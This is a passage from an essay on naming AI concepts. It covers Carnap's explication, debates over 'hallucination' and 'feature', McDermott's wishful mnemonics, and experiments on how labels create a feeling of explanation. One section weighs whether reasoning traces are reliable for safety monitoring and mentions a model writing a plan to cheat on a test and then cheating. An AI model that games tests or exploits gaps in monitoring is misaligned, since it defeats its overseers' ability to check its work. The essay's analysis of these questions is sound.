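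Physicists and geneticists could correct their ideas about "spin" and "gene" for a century because the things those words name stayed the same. Every electron has the same spin, and fruit flies in any laboratory have the gene for white or red eyes. But companies replace language models every few months. A word trained for one model is a list of numbers that may have no sensible effect in the next, and researchers who train a new vector on the same examples can't assume that it stands for the same concept. Before they could keep refining the old word's meaning, as geneticists did with "gene", they would have to show that both models have the same concept.

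## What makes a new word for an AI concept a good one?

Geneticists changed the meaning of "gene" several times, mostly in response to experimental results. Philosophers also revise and invent concepts on purpose. In *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, Chalmers (2020) defines conceptual engineering as designing, implementing and evaluating concepts. Implementing a concept means using it and trying to get others to use it too. The best-known criteria for judging the resulting concepts come from Rudolf Carnap, who was mainly interested in concepts for science and philosophy.

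### Carnap's fish

Carnap's method, which he called explication, transforms "a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The first step is to make clear which use of the old word is meant. For example, someone might say that by "salt" they mean what people keep in the kitchen, not everything a chemist would call a salt. This only states the problem. The explication is the exact concept that replaces the old one, in this case sodium chloride.

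Carnap's main example in *O explikaci* (1968), a Czech translation of the first chapter of his *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), is the word "fish". It once meant roughly "animal that lives in water", so people who called whales and seals fish were not making a mistake. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, cold-blooded vertebrates with gills. They kept the word "fish", but Carnap calls the new concept "piscis" to avoid confusion. Discoveries about animals motivated the change, but it was a change to a rule of language. Zoologists could have defined an equally exact concept that still included whales and seals. They preferred piscis because animals that live in water have little else in common, so there are few general laws about them.

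Carnap derives four criteria from such cases:

- **Similarity:** people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, although considerable differences are allowed.
- **Exactness:** explicit rules determine how to use the concept and connect it to a system of other scientific concepts.
- **Fruitfulness:** the concept appears in many general laws.
- **Simplicity:** the definition and the laws are simple. This matters mainly when two concepts are about equally good in other ways.

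All four criteria are matters of degree, and several replacements for one concept can be adequate, as Brun (2015) points out in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*. The criteria can also conflict. For example, zoologists wanted a more fruitful concept, so they made Piscis less similar to the old one than it could have been.

Sometimes one old concept needs two replacements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* describes how Carnap did this for "confirm", as in "the experiment confirmed our hypothesis". If *H* is the hypothesis and *E* the evidence, the word can mean either of two things:

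- *P*(*H* | *E*) is above some threshold, so the hypothesis is likely to be true given the evidence.
- *P*(*H* | *E*) > *P*(*H*), so the evidence makes the hypothesis more likely than before.

If a hypothesis counts as likely when its probability is above 0.8, evidence that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4 confirms it only in the sense of making it more likely, while evidence that lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.9 confirms it only in the sense of leaving it likely. Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap could explain this result because some of the assumptions hold for one sense of confirmation and some for the other.

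### Repairing a concept or building a new one

Piscis was a repair of an existing concept. Chalmers contrasts repairing a concept with building a new one, and thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to repairs. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue New Thoughts on Conceptual Engineering* (2025), Herman Cappelen described the main goal of conceptual engineering in 2018 as assessing and improving the devices people use to represent things. Chalmers objects that nobody would define bridge engineering as fixing defective bridges. He often prefers building a new concept because people can also keep the old one. Fishmongers, for instance, still have a use for the everyday concept of fish.

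Much AI vocabulary consists of old words with new uses. A word for an unnamed machine concept would be newly constructed, so it isn't obvious what it would have to resemble to meet Carnap's similarity criterion.

### Two objections

Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing an unclear concept with an exact one changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Suppose someone wants to know whether a chatbot is honest, and a researcher defines "honest" as scoring above 90% on a test. The researcher can then say exactly whether the chatbot meets that definition, but that isn't what the person wanted to know.

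Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear when people state them more precisely. This is a good answer for confirmation, where an ambiguity did cause the puzzle. It is less convincing for honesty, because the person asking isn't confused and wants to know about something the test may not measure. A new word mostly avoids the objection. Chalmers says that people who coin one can often admit that they are changing the subject and explain why the new subject is interesting. The objection applies again if they use the new concept to answer the old question, for example by treating answers that Gemma rates highly as good answers.

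In *Fixing Language* (2018), Cappelen objects that nobody has much power to change a word's meaning if it depends partly on the word's history and on facts outside speakers' minds, as many accounts of reference hold. Chalmers replies that changing how people use a word usually changes its meaning too, and that it matters little if it doesn't. For example, if everyone applied "marriage" to same-sex couples, it would make almost no practical difference if the word's history still tied it to unions of a man and a woman. Chalmers thinks the real obstacle is getting people to change their usage, and he says his own attempts have failed much more often than they have succeeded.

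Getting a new word adopted is hardly an obstacle inside a model, because researchers can add a column to the embedding matrix without having to persuade other speakers. But they don't choose the word's meaning directly, as the traces of the starting word in Gemma's synonyms suggest. Outside the model, people still have to be persuaded to use a learned word, as with any other new word.

### "Hallucination" and its rivals

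Researchers, companies and journalists commonly say that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it presents something false as a fact. *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) argues that this metaphor fails. Experts disagree about what human hallucinations are, beyond a basic definition. Hallucinations are also conscious experiences, and Pantsar and Fabry see no evidence that chatbots have any. Finally, human hallucinations occur in perception, whereas writing a sentence is a kind of action.

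These are good reasons not to take the word literally, but Pantsar and Fabry accept that few people do. A borrowed word can also lose its connection to its source. "Supervenience" had another meaning before philosophers adopted it for a relation between properties, and Chalmers sees no point in treating the new meaning as a repair of the old one. If "hallucination" is now a technical term, its imprecision is a bigger problem than its difference from the psychiatric meaning.

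OpenAI's report on GPT-4 used "hallucinate" to mean producing content that is "nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources". This definition leaves out a common kind of error, false claims copied faithfully from a source. Suppose a chatbot summarises an article that gives the wrong date for a battle. A summary that repeats the date is faithful to the article but false, while one that silently corrects it is true but unfaithful. Using a single word for both problems makes it hard to compare error rates or choose a remedy.

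Some writers prefer "confabulation", which in psychology roughly means filling gaps in memory with invented material, without intending to deceive. Pantsar and Fabry object that this word also has several meanings, and that chatbots have no personal past to misremember. But they add that a metaphor doesn't need to match its source in every way. "Confabulation" seems to match quite well in the way that matters to users, which is that chatbots invent plausible material where information is missing.

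In 2024, Hicks, Humphries and Slater proposed "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements by people who don't care whether what they say is true. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they add that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when it says true things. Pantsar and Fabry reject this metaphor too, and *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* questions whether Frankfurt's partly moral category suits language models. The claim that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth is also debatable, because developers train chatbots to give accurate answers as well as to predict text.

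Even if Hicks and colleagues are right, "bullshit" can't replace "hallucination", because it describes how a chatbot produces all its statements, while "hallucination" is supposed to pick out the false ones. A hospital that wants to know how often a chatbot is wrong couldn't use "bullshit" as its measure, since the term covers true statements too.

Pantsar and Fabry ask what would be lost if people gave up such metaphors altogether. "Factual mistake" is simple and clear, but it covers outdated information, arithmetic errors and invented court cases, which have different causes. Narrower terms would probably be more fruitful. "Invented citation", for instance, is easy to apply because anyone can check whether the cited work exists.

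It may be too late to change the general word, "hallucination". OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to the same report that the word could give people a wrong idea of how models learn, but kept using it. This is a small example of the difficulty Chalmers describes.

Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, offers an alternative to engineering such words. He draws on Wittgenstein and tries the approach on "understanding", another human word that people apply to generative AI. He accepts that more than one system of concepts can be legitimate, but doesn't treat them all as equally good. On such a view, one might accept that "understanding" means something different when applied to a chatbot, and ask what purpose the word serves there before trying to replace it.

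### What counts as a feature?

The meaning of "feature" is no more settled than that of "hallucination", though it causes less public argument. In much of machine learning, a feature is a property of the input, such as the number of links in an email being checked for spam. In interpretability, the word can mean a property the model represents, a direction in the model's activity, or one entry in the list of values that a sparse autoencoder produces.

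These senses of "feature" can give different answers to how many features a model has. Suppose a model represents whether a text is about baseball, and a sparse autoencoder has one entry for baseball players and another for scores. The model has one feature if a feature is a property the model represents, and two if a feature is an entry in the autoencoder. If any direction counts as a feature, the model has infinitely many, because every mixture of two directions is another direction.

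The autoencoder sense of "feature" is the most exact, since anyone with the same autoencoder can calculate a feature's value for any text. But it ties the concept to a particular tool, and a second autoencoder trained on the same model may produce a different list of features. A feature in the sense of a property the model represents is closer to what people want to know about, but much harder to test for.

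To be more fruitful, "feature" seems to need splitting into two terms, as "confirm" did, because in the steering experiments directions that detected a concept well were often poor at producing it. Researchers could use one term for whatever responds to a concept and another for whatever produces it. Instead of saying "the model has a feature for deception", they would then have to say either that something in the model responds to text about deception, which is unsurprising in a system trained on novels and news, or that something in the model can make it deceive, which is far more worrying.

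### A learned word by Carnap's criteria

Carnap required exact rules of use. A learned word's vector specifies thousands of exact numbers, but it is not a rule that a person can follow. A zoologist can check whether an animal has gills, but nobody can read a text and tell whether 4,096 numbers apply to it. Researchers could instead say that a word applies to a text whenever the model is more likely to answer "yes" than "no" when asked if it does. This rule is exact, but it works only for words that the model can recognise in a text as well as follow in an instruction.

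Fruitfulness is easier to measure. The experiments on control and combination show that learned words can be useful tools, but Carnap wanted concepts that appear in many laws. Chalmers similarly thinks new concepts matter mostly because of the claims people can make with them. A learned word would be fruitful in this sense if the texts it applied to also shared other properties, as animals with gills do. So far, researchers mostly know how each word affects the answers they trained it to change.

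How simple a new word is depends on who is using it. For example, one such word takes up a single token in a request, but its full definition is a long list of numbers. The simplest law about it is that it makes answers shorter.

The remaining criterion is similarity, both to the model's own concept and to a human one. If the word's meaning isn't similar to the model's concept, it names the wrong thing. The more similar it is to a human concept, the more people can rely on what they already know. Neither similarity is well established for the word trained on Gemma's favourite answers, since Gemma's own scores only weakly supported it and nobody has systematically compared it with human judgement.

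To make such a comparison, suppose that people call 40 of 100 answers good, and that Gemma applies the learned word to 50, including 30 of those 40. Together, the two concepts cover 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 answers, and 30 fall under both, so the overlap is 50%. A low figure wouldn't make the word a bad one, since zoologists had good reasons to exclude whales from fish. The answers on which people and Gemma disagreed would show what a user needs to learn. Carnap considers one person clear enough about what another means by a term if they can predict how the other would interpret it in most simple, ordinary cases. The same test could show when a user has learned a model's word well enough.

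### Three ways to name a machine concept

The spelling of a learned word matters only to the people who read and talk about the concept. Researchers can use a human word unchanged, mark it in some way, or use an arbitrary string.

| Practice | Example | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed word | "good" | Familiar, and easy to use in a sentence | Readers assume the human meaning |
| Marked borrowed word | "good" with a small M | Suggests the subject but signals a difference | Readers overlook the mark |
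| Arbitrary string | "velk" | Brings no human meaning with it | Hard to remember, and few people adopt it |

Chalmers describes similar trade-offs in philosophy. Attaching a new concept to an old word can help the concept spread, because old words are established and often prestigious, but giving one word several meanings causes confusion. New words are clearer, but it is harder to get people to use them. A compromise is to add a prefix to an old word, as Ned Block did when he introduced "access consciousness" for one strand of what people call consciousness, instead of claiming the whole word for it.

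Hewitt and colleagues favour the mark as a guard against confirmation bias, but they didn't test it on readers. One could tell two groups that Gemma rates answers by how "good" they are, adding the small M for only one group. Both groups would then predict the score for a justified refusal, which Gemma tends to rate low. If the mark works, the group that saw it should be less confident that the score will be high.

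A small M also doesn't show which machine is meant. Gemma and Gemini may have different standards for a good answer, so a label that includes the model's name would be safer. Marked names can preserve a researcher's mistake. Hewitt and colleagues named "~Singlesentence" for what they meant to teach, but the word also gave Gemma's answers a clipped tone that the name doesn't suggest.

The best choice depends on how much researchers know. If they have measured a large overlap with a human concept, a marked word is a good choice because its familiar part helps readers more than it misleads them. If nobody can yet describe the pattern, an arbitrary string is better, along with a few examples and a provisional description that researchers can correct without renaming the concept. The unmarked word is suitable only when people and the model agree on nearly all cases, including unusual ones, and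 no machine concept has yet passed this test.

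## Does naming a machine concept create a false sense of understanding?

An arbitrary name such as "velk" doesn't suggest a human meaning, but people may still feel they understand something better once it has a name. AI researchers have worried about misleading names since the 1970s, though mostly about names that are familiar words.

### McDermott's renaming test

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. He called these names wishful mnemonics because they describe what the programmer hopes the parts do. The names don't change how the program runs, so they affect only the people who read the code. A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what still needs to be shown, and McDermott thought the name would mislead that programmer most of all. He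 proposed renaming the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it carried out some part of understanding.

He also applied the test to semantic networks, which store knowledge as named items joined by named links. A network might contain IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND), which looks like a fact about happiness. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the entry looks much more dubious. The essay *Truly Part Of You* replaces every name with a random symbol, leaving G1071(G1072, G1073), which nobody could interpret.

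The test removes only the evidence that came from the name, so a part can still pass it. If G0034 sorts lists, anyone can discover this by giving it lists, and the name "sort" is then justified.

### Benchmarks and "thinking"

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) found wishful mnemonics throughout modern AI, from "neural" networks to IBM's claim that its Watson program "understands context". She made the same complaint about benchmarks, citing three widely used tests with "question answering", "reading comprehension" and "language understanding" in their names. When programs beat the human scores on these tests, headlines announced that computers read better than people, although programs could pass many of these tests by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions. Language models are much better now, but a test's name still isn't evidence of what it measures.

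Mitchell argues that these words mislead the public and can unconsciously influence experts, even if the experts use them as shorthand and know that Watson doesn't read as people do. Her evidence consists of quotations, so it doesn't show how much the words change what experts believe.

Researchers now have a similar dispute about the word "thinking". Many recent models write a long passage before their answer, which developers often call a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025, presented at ICML 2026), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues object to describing the passage this way, though they accept that it improves answers. Training typically rewards the final answer without directly scoring the steps before it, so a readable passage need not show how the model reached its answer. DeepSeek gave its R1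 model extra training partly to stop it mixing English and Chinese in these passages, which made them easier to read but not necessarily more accurate as a record.

*Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained small models to solve mazes. Some learned from search records that belonged to other mazes, and they did about as well as models trained on the correct records. The paper concludes that relying on intermediate text for safety monitoring is unwise until there is better evidence that the text corresponds to the model's internal computation.

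These results show that intermediate text can help without being a valid derivation, but they don't show that it is always uninformative. If a model writes out a plan to cheat on a test and then cheats, a person monitoring the text gets a useful warning even if the text leaves out most of the computation. Kambhampati and colleagues also go too far when they dismiss R1's "aha" moments because they say the model has no internal state that could suddenly change. A model's activity does vary from token to token, and researchers would have to measure whether it changes distinctively around "aha". Even the neutral term that Kambhampati and colleagues prefer, "derivational trace", suggests that the text records a derivation.

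### Why a name can feel like an explanation

Molière mocked doctors who said that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *The explanatory effect of a label*, tested whether such explanations satisfy people. In one example, participants read about Randy, who took an expensive painting from his office after a colleague jokingly told him to. Some read that Randy had a tendency to imitate people and obey commands. Others read that he had "Depathapy", followed by the same description. The researchers had invented the name, so it added no information.

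In each of the three experiments, 160 American adults rated how satisfying the explanation was on a scale of 1 to 7. The wording became more explicit about causes with each experiment.

| What the explanation mentions | With the name | Without the name |
|---|---|---|
| A tendency | 4.40 | 3.40 |
| A condition defined by a tendency | 4.39 | 3.58 |
| A condition that causes a tendency | 4.08 | about 4.3 |

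The paper prints 3.74 for the last figure, but this is probably a misprint for 4.34. Giffin and colleagues report that the unnamed explanation was 0.41 standard deviations more satisfying in the third experiment than in the second. With a standard deviation of about 1.85, that is 0.76 points, which added to the second experiment's 3.58 gives 4.34. Their other tests also fit 4.34 much better than 3.74.

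The name therefore helped only when the explanation didn't already mention a cause. In the first experiment, the name also raised agreement that everyone with the tendency shared a cause, from 3.73 to 4.21. It didn't significantly change whether people thought experts recognised the disorder. Giffin and colleagues conclude that people treat a name as a sign of a hidden cause. This is often reasonable, since many disease names do mark a shared cause, but here they had no evidence of one. Other researchers have replicated the effect and found that it persisted when people judged the explanations from memory a week later.

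Technical words can have a similar effect. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) ran nine experiments with 6,698 people for *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*. Some of the explanations they tested merely restated what needed explaining, such as "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". Adding a phrase about colliding charged leptons raised satisfaction by 0.68 points. Jargon had no clear effect on explanations that described every step. People seemed to assume that the jargon filled a gap, and invented words like "dryholysis" also raised satisfaction.

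The illusion shrank when participants had to write their own explanation. Their satisfaction with circular explanations then dropped by 0.42 points for those containing jargon and rose slightly for those in plain language. A researcher who feels that a new word has explained something could also try writing out an explanation.

A name also seems more explanatory when other people use it. In *Explaining without Information* (2018), Hemmatian and Sloman compared labels in common use with labels that few people used, including some newly coined by groups of experts who had made the discovery. Participants in four experiments judged explanations with the uncommon labels to be worse, even when the label only named the thing to be explained. In the two experiments with newly coined labels, most participants couldn't report that common use had influenced them.

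Hemmatian (2020) later tested 14 diagnoses with 1,054 people. Common use of a label again made circular explanations seem better and strengthened the belief that the symptoms shared a cause. According to *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?*, even mental health professionals showed the same preference. In *Label Entrenchment Heuristic in Political Communities*, Molnar and Sloman report that American partisans found a circular explanation more informative when a particular political community commonly used its label than when no community did.

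Giffin and colleagues found that a new name made explanations seem better than no name did, whereas Hemmatian and Sloman found that a new name made them seem worse than an established one did. Together, the results suggest that a new name feels somewhat explanatory and becomes more so as people adopt it. If so, a word for a machine concept would become more misleading as it spread through a research group, even if the group learned nothing more about the concept.

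### Mislabelled neurons and features

Interpretability researchers usually name part of a network after looking at the text that activates it most. This can produce a name that is accurate but too broad, as with the sentiment neuron. OpenAI trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, and one unit in it could sort film reviews into positive and negative with about 92% accuracy. Reviews consist largely of praise and complaint, so the result doesn't show what the unit would track in a contract or a weather report.

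In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues found the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences from one collection of text often had an obvious theme, but with another collection, the same neuron could seem to stand for something quite different. Each collection covered only a small part of English, so a researcher who used just one could choose a convincing name and never find out that it was wrong.

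Looking only at the strongest examples causes a similar problem within a single collection. Suppose a feature is active in 1,000 passages, and its ten strongest examples are all about baseball. If only 300 of the passages mention baseball, the label "baseball" is wrong for the other 700, even though it fits every example the researcher looked at.

Automatic labelling makes it possible to measure such errors. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. To score each description, they had GPT-4 use it alone to predict the neuron's activity on each token of a text, then compared the predictions with the real activity. Only a little over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang and colleagues examined the most confident of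 these descriptions and still found high error rates, and little evidence that the neurons had the causal role the descriptions implied.

Sparse autoencoders, which were supposed to find features that are easier to name, detected the concepts in their own labels much less reliably than the other methods in the AxBench comparison did.

A label can also predict a feature's activity without revealing anything the model has learned. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose parameters were random numbers, so the models had learned nothing from text. Automatic labels for their features still scored about as well as labels for features in trained models, probably because many of the features respond to particular words in the input. A feature that is active whenever the word "court" appears is easy to label, but it isn't evidence that the model has a concept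 of law.

### Does a fresh word reduce the bias?

The argument for coining new words, made in the position paper, is that a familiar label such as "honesty" can make people overlook the cases that don't fit it. With a coined word such as "velk", people have to look at the examples to find out what it covers, and an example that doesn't fit a familiar idea is less likely to seem like an error.

But a new word may also lead people to assume a single cause. If they hear that a model refused a request "because of velk", they may think one thing inside the model caused the refusal, when the only evidence might be a set of similar refusals, which could have several causes. The Depathapy experiments suggest that people readily make this inference about human behaviour. Giffin and colleagues warn that the effect may be limited to categories that people expect to have a hidden cause. An unexplained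 pattern in a neural network seems to be such a category, though nobody appears to have tested this.

The experiments used names that hint at a meaning. "Depathapy" sounds like an illness, and "dryholysis" resembles "hydrolysis". Both versions in the second Depathapy experiment mentioned a condition, so the name's medical sound alone probably doesn't explain that result. A code such as G0034 might still feel much less explanatory than either name.

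People who discuss velk will also probably end up explaining it as "a kind of caution", and listeners may then remember "caution" and forget the differences. Most of the learned words in published experiments had familiar names from the start, such as "~short" or "~kidmode". Self-verbalization could speed up the shift to familiar words, because it is meant to put the vector into ordinary language.

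Apparently no one has measured whether new words reduce bias about machine concepts. Researchers could show several groups the same examples of a feature that resembles caution but differs from it systematically. One group would see the label "caution", another "velk", another "G0034", and the last no label. Participants would rate how well they understood the feature, then predict whether it would be active in new texts. If the "caution" group made more mistakes than the others where the feature differs from human caution, the familiar word would have caused bias. The same experiment could also show that the new word created a false sense of understanding, if the "velk" group felt more confident than the group without a label but predicted no better.

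### Renaming one learned word

McDermott's test is easy to apply to a learned word, because researchers can change the word's spelling without changing any of the model's answers. For example, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word on the answers Gemma scored highest and describe it as Gemma's own sense of "good", but they could have called it G0034.

A reader would know that "extremely G0034" produced an effusive recipe, that "extremely not G0034" produced a refusal, and that Gemma scored the first kind of answer somewhat higher on average. Unlike the HAPPINESS entry in a semantic network, G0034 clearly affects the model's answers. But "enthusiastic" or "willing to help" would fit these results about as well as "good". The name "good" comes only from how the researchers chose the training answers. "Trained on Gemma's high scores" would be clumsier but limited to what they know.

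The word for single-sentence answers does much better on this test. If it were called G0035, people could see that it cut Gemma's answers to a sentence or two, and most would probably suggest a name about brevity. They might choose "terse", which would also cover the answers' clipped tone. Researchers could run the test properly by showing people answers written with and without a coded word and asking them to name the difference. The original name would be justified if most people independently suggested a similar one.
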